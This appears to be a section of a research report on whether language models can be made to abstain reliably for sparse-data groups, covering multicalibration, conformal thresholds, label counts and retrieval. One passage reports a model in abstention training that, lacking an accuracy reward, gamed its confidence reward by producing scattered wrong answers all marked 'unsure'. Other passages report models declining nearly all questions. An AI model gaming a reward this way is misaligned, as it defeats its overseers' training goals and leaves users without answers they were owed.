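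At its chosen threshold, RareAlert flagged 77.8% of patients with a rare disease and 6.5% of the others. About 82% of the flagged patients had a rare disease, in a dataset where about 27% of all patients had one. At the same rates, in a population where 5% of patients have a rare disease, RareAlert would flag about 101 of every 1,000 patients, and about 39 of those 101 would have one.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
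|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 39 | 11 |
| No rare disease | 62 | 888 |

Only 39% of the flagged patients would have a rare disease. Flagging may still be worthwhile if it leads to a specialist's review rather than straight to expensive tests. The 11 missed patients would be hard to find among the 899 who were not flagged, and their doctors might take the absence of a flag as reassurance. Doctors also miss many such patients without help. On a separate set of 1,287 cases, Chen and colleagues found that 23 unaided doctors suspected a rare disease in 37% of the patients who had one, while the researchers' system flagged 78%.

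## Can recalibration or separate thresholds repair the unevenness?

Several statistical methods can correct a language model's confidence separately for each group without changing the model itself. They can stop the model from being systematically overconfident about a group, but they need labelled questions from that group, and sparse-data regions have few. One popular guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among the answers that users receive.

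### Recalibrating each group

Temperature scaling, the simplest repair, divides the model's raw scores for the options by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. With two options and $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The developer picks the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled examples. Platt scaling, which Grimbly used on African languages, fits two numbers instead of one. Either method can use different values for each group.

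Neither recalibration nor separate thresholds are guaranteed to work with small samples. If a developer has 50 labelled questions from a group and the model gets 40% of them right, the group's true accuracy could be about 14 points higher or lower, and the recalibrated confidence could be off by as much.

Recalibration leaves the order of answers within a group unchanged, but it changes the order between groups. Suppose a raw confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.9 in English and 0.6 in Swahili. A shared threshold of 0.8 now releases the English answer and withholds the Swahili one. Recalibrating each group and then applying one threshold is therefore the same as giving each group its own threshold on the raw confidence.

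Grimbly cites research from 2024 in which models stated nearly the same confidence for every answer in low-resource languages. Platt scaling would change that value to the models' average accuracy in those languages. Users would get a more accurate warning, but with a threshold the models would still answer either every question or none.

### Multicalibration

A correction for a whole language can still average over very different questions. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration. The developer lists the groups to protect, which may overlap, and chooses a tolerance $\alpha$. Confidence is multicalibrated if

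$$\bigl|\,\text{accuracy of group } S \text{ at confidence } v \;-\; v\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every listed group } S \text{ and every confidence } v,$$

leaving out at most a share $\alpha$ of each group.

The algorithm sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and checks each combination of a group and a bin that contains enough examples. If average confidence there differs too much from accuracy, it shifts the confidence of all those answers by the difference. Correcting one group can miscalibrate another that overlaps with it, so the algorithm repeats the checks until no combination needs correcting. It eventually stops because every correction brings the confidences closer to the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount.

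For example, a model gives 200 answers in Swahili, all with a confidence of 0.4, and gets 80 right. It gets 60 of 100 right on well-documented subjects and 20 of 100 on obscure ones. Confidence is perfectly calibrated for Swahili but has an AUROC of 0.5. The developer then lists two groups, all Swahili questions and obscure Swahili questions. The algorithm lowers confidence on the obscure questions to 0.2. The Swahili answers still at 0.4 are now 60% accurate, so it raises those to 0.6. AUROC rises to 0.71 because the list of groups separates obscure questions from the rest. Recalibrating Swahili as a whole could not have raised AUROC, because all the answers had the same confidence.

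The cost depends mainly on the smallest group. If every listed group makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, the number of labelled examples that is enough grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}}.$$

Adding more groups raises the bound on required examples only slightly, but lowering the smallest group's share from 10% to 1% multiplies it by about 32. This is a worst-case bound, so real problems may need far fewer examples. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a group may have too few examples for multicalibration to provide a meaningful guarantee.

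Multicalibration also protects only groups that the system can recognise in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The forecast was far too high for the two dry days, but nobody could have identified those days beforehand. Multicalibration likewise can't protect patients with an ultra-rare disease if their findings look like those of a common one.

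### Multicalibration on language models

In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied multicalibration to four small open models. Questions do not come sorted into groups, so the researchers created groups by clustering questions with similar meanings and by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it required high-school knowledge.

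They found that the original patching method overfits because some combinations of group and bin contain very few examples. Their version patches larger sets of answers and stops when the next set is too small or when error on held-out examples stops falling. The table shows the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on exam questions, calculated as the square root of their squared measure.

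| | Law | Medicine | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36 points | 25 points | 30 points |
| Original patching | 21 points | 14 points | 28 points |
| Improved patching | 9 points | 8 points | 25 points |
| One Platt-style formula for all questions | 10 points | 8 points | 26 points |

The method in the last row uses no groups, yet it does almost as well as the improved patching. Most of the models' overconfidence was therefore common to all these topics, and a single formula could remove it. This is encouraging for a developer with few labels, but exam topics in English probably differ much less than English and Ewe do. The guarantee also holds only for questions like those in the calibration set.

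### Training for the same reliability in every group

Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, addressed the problem that Jones and colleagues had found, where a stricter threshold makes a group's released answers less accurate. They train the classifier to satisfy a condition called sufficiency. Once we know the features $\Phi(x)$ that the classifier extracts from an input, knowing the group $D$ should tell us nothing more about the right label $Y$:

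$$P(Y = 1 \mid \Phi(x), D = a) = P(Y = 1 \mid \Phi(x), D = b) \quad \text{for all groups } a, b.$$

Features like these make it possible to calibrate confidence within every group. Bu and colleagues prove that raising the threshold on a confidence score calibrated this way never lowers any group's accuracy, as in the earlier case of confidence calibrated within Swahili.

The sufficiency method fits a separate small classifier for each group on the shared features. For each training example, it checks whether the classifier for that example's group predicts the label better than the classifier for a randomly chosen group. If so, the group still carries information about the label that the features lack, and training penalises the difference. This requires a group label for every training example. If a group has only a few dozen examples, its classifier will probably fit noise, and the penalty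 will then reflect that noise.

Bu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with two labels each, including CelebA. In CelebA, they grouped people only as men and women, so the theorem does not cover blond men as a separate group. Membership in that group depends on hair color, which is the label the classifier has to predict.

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a method that avoids retraining. The method takes a score and a group and returns a yes-or-no decision, sometimes made partly at random, that satisfies sufficiency. But the scores must already be calibrated within each group, which requires labels from each group.

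### A separate conformal threshold for each group

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without assuming that the model is any good. The developer takes $n$ labelled examples from a group and gives each a score, for instance one minus the model's probability for the right answer. If the right answer should be in the returned set at a rate of at least $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

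$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, the system returns every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds for the group if its new questions come from the same population as the labelled ones.

With a target of 90%, the method needs at least nine examples. With eight, $k$ is 9 but there is no ninth score, so the system has to return every possible answer. A target of 95% needs at least 19 examples.

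With nine examples, the guarantee holds only on average over all the samples that a developer might have drawn. With 20 examples and a 90% target, the set coverage of a deployed system has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and roughly one system in 14 would fall below 80%. Vangala and Navya measured the same spread on African-language text and found that it fell to about 3 points with 100 labels and 2 points with 200. They conclude that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough. With only 20 labels, the system also sent 17.5% of news articles to a person, compared with 10.9% when it used all the available labels.

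The labelled examples also need to resemble what users send. When Vangala and Navya chose thresholds on one official part of a collection of tweets and tested them on another, set coverage in Moroccan Arabic was only 79.8%. When they mixed the two parts and split them at random, it was 90%.

A more serious weakness is that, when Vangala and Navya's system sorts tweets into positive, negative and neutral, the guarantee limits its wrong automatic labels to 10% of all tweets, not 10% of those it labels. The table shows the difference for two languages absent from the training data.

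| | Oromo | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled automatically, threshold from other languages | 9.3% | 16.8% |
| Right among those | 33.8% | 37.6% |
| Wrong automatic labels, share of all tweets | 6.2% | 10.5% |
| Sent to a person, language's own threshold | 96.8% | 95.0% |

With the threshold from other languages, the automatic labels were no better than chance. The 10% limit was still met in Oromo because it applies to errors as a share of all tweets, and the system labelled very few. With a threshold set for Oromo, the system labelled just 3.2% of tweets, so every label could have been wrong without breaking the limit. A user who acts on the labels needs a limit on selective error, the share of those labels that are wrong. Certifying that limit takes more labelled data.

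### Equal reliability or equally short lists

A shared conformal threshold balances one group against another. In *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that the groups' deviations from the target, weighted by their shares $p_g$, cancel out:

$$\sum_g p_g\,(\text{set coverage of group } g - \text{target}) = 0.$$

If a group that makes up a tenth of the questions falls 12.5 points short of the target, the rest exceed it by only 1.4 points on average. The same arithmetic hid a minority's overconfidence in a pooled calibration check.

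Separate thresholds give every group the same set coverage, but some groups then get longer lists of possible answers. Gao and colleagues prove that this must happen if the groups that need looser thresholds already got longer lists under a shared threshold. Forcing every group's lists to have the same average length makes set coverage unequal again. A developer can equalize either set coverage or average list length, but generally not both.

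The effects were modest in their experiments. On sentence pairs from ten genres of English, the coverage of the sets under a shared threshold was typically 1.5 points off target. Separate thresholds fixed that and changed the average set size by about 0.05 labels. Making all the sets the same size then changed coverage by about 2.1 points.

The effects are much larger when a model performs far better on one group than another. When Yao and colleagues gave each of 51 languages its own conformal threshold, every language reached at least 91% set coverage on average. But the sets averaged 3.0 intents in English and up to 21.5 in other languages, which is too many for a voice assistant to act on. The system withheld a right answer for 61% of Swahili requests, compared with 28% of English ones.

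Equally short lists may matter more to users than lists that include the right answer equally often (equal coverage). *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such lists, called prediction sets, improved decisions for different groups. Groups gained more equally when their sets were similar in size, while equal coverage often made the gains less equal. The tests used a language model in place of human decision-makers, though the methods ranked in the same order as in earlier experiments with people. But in diagnosis, equal list lengths would leave the right disease off the list more often for patients whose diseases are least represented in the training data.

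### No guarantee for each individual

A patient wants to know whether the prediction is reliable for them, not for their group on average. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that without assumptions about the data, a method can guarantee this only with predictions too vague to be useful. If no recorded patient has exactly the same findings, the data cannot rule out that the right answer changes abruptly for those findings.

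In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, in which the prediction is right 95% of the time in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, including subgroups nobody has thought to name. A crude solution is to make the prediction right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of its members. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better when the prediction is a range for a number, such as a fall in blood pressure, so the ranges have to become very wide.

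For subgroups as small as one patient in a thousand, the crude solution has to be right 99.995% of the time. With fewer than 19,999 labelled cases, conformal prediction at that level would return every possible answer.

A guarantee is still possible for a limited list of subgroups chosen in advance, or if we assume, for example, that similar patients have similar outcomes. That assumption is hardest to check where there are few patients to compare.

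### How many labels a small group needs

Suppose a service must show, with 90% confidence, that at most 5% of the answers it releases to a group are wrong. The most economical test is to check $n$ released answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were 5% or more, the chance of that would be at most $0.95^n$. So

$$0.95^n \le 0.10 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.10}{\ln 0.95} \approx 44.9,$$

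and the service needs 45 answers without an error. If it finds one error, it needs 77 in total, and with two it needs 105.

This assumes that the developer chose the threshold beforehand. A developer who tries 50 thresholds and keeps the best may have found one that passed by luck. To account for this, a Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 10% risk among the 50 tests, leaving 0.2% for each, so each test needs 122 answers without an error. Testing the thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stopping at the first failure avoids the correction, but the first threshold still has to release 45 answers.

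If the threshold releases only 10% of questions, getting 45 released answers requires about 450 labelled questions. The table shows the same calculation for other error limits.

| Highest acceptable selective error | Released answers, one threshold | Released answers, 50 thresholds | Questions at 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 28 | 110 to 280 |
| 10% | 22 | 59 | 220 to 590 |
| 5% | 45 | 122 | 450 to 1,220 |
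| 1% | 230 | 619 | 2,300 to 6,190 |

With a fixed threshold, experts need to check only the released answers, which saves most of the labelling. The developer still has to collect about 450 real questions from the group to get 45 released answers.

These are minimum numbers, and a good system will often fail with so few. A system with a true error rate of 2% has a 40% chance of giving 45 answers without an error. For a better than 80% chance of passing, it needs about 180 released answers, with up to five errors allowed. A system with a true error rate of 4% needs around 2,000 for the same chance. Certification therefore requires few answers only when a system is far better than the standard requires.

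### Why small groups look badly calibrated

A developer with few labels might check ECE instead, but small samples bias it upwards. ECE ignores whether a bin's gap is positive or negative, so chance errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling.

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and a bin contains ten answers at a confidence of 0.7. On average seven will be right, but the actual number is often five, six, eight or nine. The average gap in such a bin is 11 points. With $n$ answers spread evenly over $M$ bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of roughly

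$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\times\;\text{average of }\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\times\;\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the confidence in each bin. With ten bins covering the range from 0 to 1, that is about 0.10 for 100 answers, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000.

A report could therefore show an ECE of 0.01 for English and 0.10 for a small language even if the model is perfectly calibrated in both. Evaluators can avoid this misleading difference by using the same number of questions for every group, or by simulating what a calibrated model would score on a sample of each group's size. Neither method makes a small sample more informative, so if a language has only 100 labelled questions, a real calibration gap of a few points will be hard to distinguish from sampling noise.

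### A small state and an ultra-rare disease

The labels for a small state's tenancy law are obtainable but expensive. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check an answer, 450 questions take more than 110 hours. The answer key has to be nearly perfect, because one right answer marked wrong raises the number of released answers needed from 45 to 77. When the state changes its notice periods, the labels on that subject are no longer valid. More labels also cannot certify a system that is not accurate enough. Curran and colleagues found errors in 61% of the responses about Sydney that they checked, so a threshold would have to discard most responses and separate right from wrong very accurately.

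There may be too few patients with an ultra-rare disease to certify an error rate for it. A country of five million has fewer than 50 people with any one such disease. Certifying a 5% error rate for that disease would require the system to release a diagnosis for nearly all of them and get every one right. If the system released a diagnosis for only 10% of patients, certification would require 450 patients, about nine times as many as the country has.

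Conformal prediction can use a separate threshold for each disease without knowing in advance which one the patient has. The system lists every candidate disease for which the patient's score is within that disease's threshold. If new patients with a disease resemble the labelled patients who had it, the right diagnosis will be on the list at the target rate.

Setting a separate threshold for each disease with a 90% guarantee requires at least nine labelled patients per disease, or about 63,000 for 7,000 rare diseases. Any disease with fewer than nine has to appear on every patient's list. A doctor would get a list that meets the guarantee but is useless because it includes most of the little-known diseases.

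### Borrowing labels from other groups

Small groups could share labelled examples with similar groups, such as other states, languages or diseases. Liu and colleagues studied a version of this, giving labels of similar difficulty the same conformal threshold, and found that it often balanced usefulness and fairness well. Sharing makes thresholds steadier because each is based on more examples.

Pooling groups gives a guarantee for the pool as a whole, not for each group in it. Suppose five states contribute equally to the pool, with an error rate of 2% in four of them and 12% in the fifth. The pooled error rate is 4%, so with enough labels the pool would pass a 5% limit while users in the fifth state faced more than twice the permitted error rate. If the developer checks ten released answers from that state, there is a 28% chance that none will be wrong. The developer would need to check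 19 to have at least a 90% chance of seeing an error.

Pooling can still save labels, because detecting a large difference between a group and the pool takes fewer labels than certifying a low error rate. A statistical model can also start with the pool's average and adjust its estimate towards a group's own results as labels come in. But with no labels from the group, the estimate is just the pool's average, and the developer doesn't know how similar the group is to the pool.

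In Vangala and Navya's results, pooling mostly worked on news articles but often failed on tweets. On news articles, a shared threshold kept 13 of 16 languages above the target or no more than two points below it. On tweets, seven of the 12 languages in the training data fell more than two points short. For Oromo and Tigrinya, which had contributed no labels, the threshold set on the other 12 languages released answers with chance-level accuracy. This would not have been visible in the pooled results, where overall set coverage was 90.1%.

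Grouping diseases by difficulty is also a problem for those with the least data, because the developer needs data from patients who have a disease to measure how well the model recognises it. The developer could group diseases by symptoms or affected gene instead, but diseases grouped this way may have very different amounts of training text.

### Unknown and overlapping groups

Separate thresholds work best when every question belongs to one known group. A tenant's question in Somali about a notice period in a small Australian state belongs to at least three, for the language, the state and tenancy law. With 16 languages, eight jurisdictions and five areas of law, there are 640 combinations, and setting a threshold for each would take 28,800 released answers at 45 per combination. Multicalibration avoids dividing the data this way because its groups can overlap, so one labelled question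 can count towards all three. But confidence could be well calibrated for each of the three groups and still be badly wrong for Somali speakers asking about tenancy in that state, unless the developer lists that combination as a group too.

*Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair for such hidden gaps. A system might give men and women equal set coverage overall but not within each occupation. The method adjusts the scores to shift coverage within an occupation from the better-served sex to the other. It then sets a threshold for each sex as before, which avoids dividing the calibration data into ever smaller cells. The formal guarantee still applies only to each sex overall, and the developer needs labelled examples from each occupation to find the gaps.

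If the groups aren't supplied, software can look for them, as Detommaso and colleagues did with clusters. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) learns them from the model's representation of the input. Such methods can find a group that the developer overlooked if the labelled data contain enough of its members. Automatic identification also tends to be least accurate for the groups that need it most. Vangala and Navya point out that language-identification software is weaker in low-resource languages, so some Somali text could be given another language's threshold.

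None of these methods can sort a question about local law by state if the question doesn't show where the user lives, so the system still has to prompt the user for their state.

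## Can training or retrieval make models abstain in the right places?

Recalibration and separate thresholds act on an answer after the model produces it. Developers can also train the model to decline when it is unsure, or give it documents to consult so it needs to decline less often. Most studies of these methods report averages. The few that report results separately for obscure subjects or low-resource languages suggest that an abstention rule learned on well-documented questions lets through too many errors on obscure ones. They also suggest that retrieval helps only when the right document exists and the search finds it.

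### A scoring rule that makes "I don't know" worthwhile

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, so training a model for high scores teaches it to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it checked gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

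The paper proposes that each question state a confidence target $t$, and that a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p \cdot 1 \;-\; (1-p)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The expected score from answering is above zero, the score for declining, when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. This is Chow's rule again, with a refusal penalty of $1-t$. A wrong answer loses 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 points at 0.9.

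Under ordinary scoring, a model that is 30% sure of a notice period gains 0.3 points on average by guessing. At $t = 0.75$, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, it loses 1.8 points on average by guessing, because $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$.

Such a penalty does little for sparse-data regions if the test reports only a total score. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions concern one small state's law and the model guesses at all of them with 30% accuracy. It loses 36 points out of 1,000, which a slightly better result on mainstream questions would offset. Evaluators would have to publish the score for each group.

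The rule also assumes that the model has a usable estimate of $p$. If the model's confidence in its Yoruba answers hardly separates right ones from wrong ones, and fewer than 75% of them are right, the best it can do at $t = 0.75$ is decline nearly every Yoruba question.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Small open models mostly ignore a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 short factual questions. Half came from TriviaQA, a general trivia set, and half from PopQA, with equal numbers from each tenth of its popularity range. The prompt stated that declining earns $t$ points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the probability of being right, $p$, is greater than $t$.

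At $t = 0.75$, all 12 versions scored worse than a model that declined every question would have. On average they declined 20% of the questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%, but with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold. The models had mainly reacted to the wording, though a deployer who saw only the jump from 20% to 91% might conclude that they had weighed their confidence against the threshold.

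Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They still barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond, but raising the threshold hardly changed how often they declined real questions. Leading commercial models seem to do better. In an earlier test that Moon summarises, four of them declined more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than they would have by always declining.

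The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model in a new chat whether its own answer was correct and recorded the probability the model assigned to "yes". Moon then recalibrated this probability on labelled questions and released the answer only if the result exceeded $t$.

| Threshold | Told it may abstain: answered / right among those | External threshold: answered / right among those |
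|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 82% | 46% / 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% / 84% | 17% / 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% / 81% | 4% / 89% |

The external threshold works as intended, but the labels used to recalibrate it came from the test questions. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA at $t = 0.75$, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had declined them all, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right. When the threshold was recalibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the only problem was that the models declined too many questions.

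This is the study's most informative result about obscure subjects. A developer who calibrates on well-known subjects and deploys on little-known ones can expect the harmful kind of error. The questions in the two sets are also phrased differently, so popularity may not be the only cause. Yao and colleagues cite a similar 2020 finding by Kamath and colleagues that abstention based on a model's output probabilities works poorly on questions from a new domain.

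### Payoffs and principles in the prompt

Users of a commercial chatbot can change only the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a prompt that includes a request for the model's confidence, a points system and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" scores 0.4. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, or $p > 0.7$.

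They tested it on PopQA. After each refusal, they made the model give its best guess, which shows how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and the last column is calculated from the published rates.

| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | Answered | Wrong among answered | Right but withheld, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 97% | 53.3% | under 1% |
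| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 26% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 8% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 9% |

A plain instruction to admit uncertainty made Llama 3 8B answer only 0.2% of the questions. The full prompt avoided such a severe drop, but more than a third of GPT-5 mini's answers were still wrong. A calibrated model that followed the payoffs would have been right in at least 70% of its answers. A simple threshold on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence did slightly better than the full prompt.

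I-CALM did beat that threshold on average across three models. Zong and colleagues measure the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, and I-CALM's figure was 28.7% higher in relative terms. PopQA contains many obscure subjects, so this is some evidence of a benefit where data are thin. But the main results pool obscure and famous subjects, and the gain could differ between them.

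### Training a model to say "unsure"

If instructions work poorly, a developer can train the model to abstain. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely.

For each training question, the model writes ten replies, each with an answer and the word "sure" or "unsure". A second, smaller model groups answers that mean the same thing. An answer in a group of five or more counts as confident, and one in a smaller group does not. The confidence reward for a reply is then

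$$R_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the group has at least 5 answers and the reply says "sure"}\\ 1 & \text{if the group has fewer than 5 and the reply says "unsure"}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Replies get a separate reward for a correct answer and another for the correct format. Training makes replies more likely if they earn more than the average for their group of ten, and less likely otherwise. After training, the system treats "unsure" as a refusal.

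Without the accuracy reward, the model abstained on almost everything. It learned to produce scattered wrong answers and mark them all "unsure", which earned the full confidence reward.

Suppose a state's notice period is 60 days, and the model answers "90 days" six times, "60 days" three times and "30 days" once. A reply of "90 days, sure" earns the confidence reward, and "90 days, unsure" does not. The accuracy reward favours "60 days", but it is the same whether the reply says "sure" or "unsure". Neither reward trains the model to doubt an error it makes consistently. The earlier tests with repeated samples found that chat models often repeat their confident errors about obscure subjects.

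An and Xu trained two models on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and tested them on Pararel and three other sets. Their reliability score, from 0 to 100, combines how well a model still answers questions it could answer before training with how well it declines those it could not. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Test set | Right before training | Right answers given after training | Reliability | Best rival method |
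|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel (used for training) | 48.8% | 59.4% | 74.3 | 79.0 |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 61.7% | 70.8 | 65.0 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% | 52.4% | 62.3 | 57.0 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 37.1% | 21.7% | 61.3 | 53.0 |

The method transfers to new questions better than its rivals, which is an advantage for subjects with no training examples. But the extra caution also made the model lose about a tenth of its right answers on TriviaQA and over two fifths on Natural Questions, where its knowledge was weakest. The second model, Qwen2.5 7B, lost about 1% and 26%, respectively. An and Xu report results by test set, not by how rare a subject is, so their results don't show how users with rare questions fared.

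Moon tried to train a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to follow stated thresholds, using examples at 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold not used in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to over 93%. After training at four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same line still made it answer questions it had been declining. Training worked better on a different model, Qwen2.5 7B, so the failure may be specific to one model or training recipe.

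Moon found that the trained OLMo model chose which questions to decline no better than a policy based on other models' results on the same questions. The model had apparently learned which questions are hard in general. That would help it decline obscure questions as a class, but it would not help it tell its right answers about obscure subjects from its wrong ones.

### Confidence from inside the model

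Zhou and colleagues looked for a better signal in other languages without retraining the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in the version of Llama 3 they tested), and normally only the last layer produces output probabilities. They applied the same output step to earlier layers and recorded how much probability each gave to the model's final answer.

In English, calibration kept improving up to the last layer, but in most other languages it peaked a few layers earlier. The proposed explanation is that these earlier layers represent meaning in a way languages share, while training dominated by English shapes the last layer most. For each language, the LACE method finds the layers that are better calibrated than the last one and averages their probabilities.

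The next table gives results on exam questions in 15 languages for Llama 3 and for Aya, a model designed for multilingual use. The first three rows come from the half of the questions used to choose the layers, and the last two from the other half.

| | Llama 3: ECE / AUROC | Aya: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| English, last layer | 0.05 / 0.80 | 0.21 / 0.75 |
| High-resource languages, last layer | 0.22 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.71 |
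| Low-resource languages, last layer | 0.23 / 0.61 | 0.30 / 0.65 |
| All languages, last layer | 0.22 / 0.64 | 0.24 / 0.68 |
| All languages, LACE | 0.06 / 0.73 | 0.11 / 0.68 |

Llama's AUROC rose by 0.09, which recalibrating each language cannot do. The earlier layers therefore contain information about errors that the last layer loses. Aya's calibration improved but its AUROC did not, and on a reading test it fell from 0.73 to 0.70.

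These gains are averages over all the languages, so Yoruba may have gained less than German. More reassuringly, LACE improved calibration outside English, where improvement was most needed. On mathematics problems, it halved Llama's ECE outside English, from 38% to 19%, while English got slightly worse (15% to 18%). On open factual questions, ECE outside English fell from 26% to 21%. A developer could avoid the loss in English by keeping the last layer for that language.

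A model can have a low ECE and still give users few answers. In Bengali, where Llama solved 18% of the mathematics problems, using the best layer cut the ECE of one confidence measure from 66% to 1.6%. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, or about 20%, so a confidence threshold of 80% would withhold most of the answers. LACE also needs labelled questions in each language and access to the model's internal layers, which commercial chatbot developers do not give their customers.

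### Feedback in related languages

An earlier method needs no such access. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) had a model answer a question, criticise its own answer in three languages related to the user's, and then use those criticisms to decide whether the answer was true. The model abstained if it decided the answer was false.

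The score is the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or declined when it would have been wrong. The low-resource group was Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi, Nepali, Malayalam and Kannada. For GPT-4 on exam questions, that group scored 67.8% with criticism in related languages and 61.7% with criticism only in English. In high-resource languages, the scores were 78.5% and 78.9%, respectively. This is one of the few fixes that helped almost only the low-resource group, though that group still scored more than ten points lower.

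The measure favors refusals, since a model that would get only 36% of the questions right scores 64% by declining all of them. The seven languages also have far more text than Ewe or Wolof, and the questions were machine-translated, which can make a language look easier than it is.

*CausalAbstain* (2025) added a causal analysis of how feedback should affect the decision, and reports the best multilingual results among the methods it compared on two datasets. Like its predecessor, it prompts the model several times for each question. Feng and colleagues' version takes five calls. Translating the question into English takes one extra call, and it nearly closed the coverage gap for voice requests.

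### What retrieval can and cannot add

All these methods help a model detect gaps in its knowledge. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is meant to fill those gaps instead. A search program selects documents that seem relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer with those documents in the prompt.

Let $q$ be the chance that the right document exists in the collection and the search finds it. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy when it has that document and $b$ its accuracy when it does not. Then

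$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)\,b.$$

Suppose $a$ is 95% everywhere. For a well-documented subject with $q = 0.95$ and $b = 0.7$, accuracy rises from 70% to 94%. For a small state's law with $q = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, it rises from 20% to 65%. Accuracy improves more for the small state, but over a third of the answers about its law are still wrong. If the model sounds equally sure whenever it has a document, users asking about the small state can't tell from its tone that their answers are less reliable.

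Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three commercial legal research tools between March and May 2024 to measure how often the tools fail in practice. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, missed the point or gave no source.

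| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over a sixth |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, and they have probably improved since. Errors were slightly more common on questions about a particular jurisdiction or period than on general ones. But error rates were also high on general questions, such as those from the bar exam, so thin coverage was only part of the problem.

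Of the three products, Ask Practical Law AI comes closest to a service with a small collection, because it searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, not statutes or court decisions. It gave far more incomplete responses than the others, as a cautious system should. Yet about half of its remaining responses contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. The products differ in other ways too, but the small collection did not ensure that the answers Ask Practical Law AI did give were sound.

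Magesh and colleagues also found that poor searches contributed to 47% of the hallucinated responses from Lexis+ AI. Documents that did not legally apply, such as overruled decisions or documents from the wrong jurisdiction, contributed to 38%. For Westlaw, the most common cause was faulty reasoning (61%), often after the system had retrieved relevant documents.

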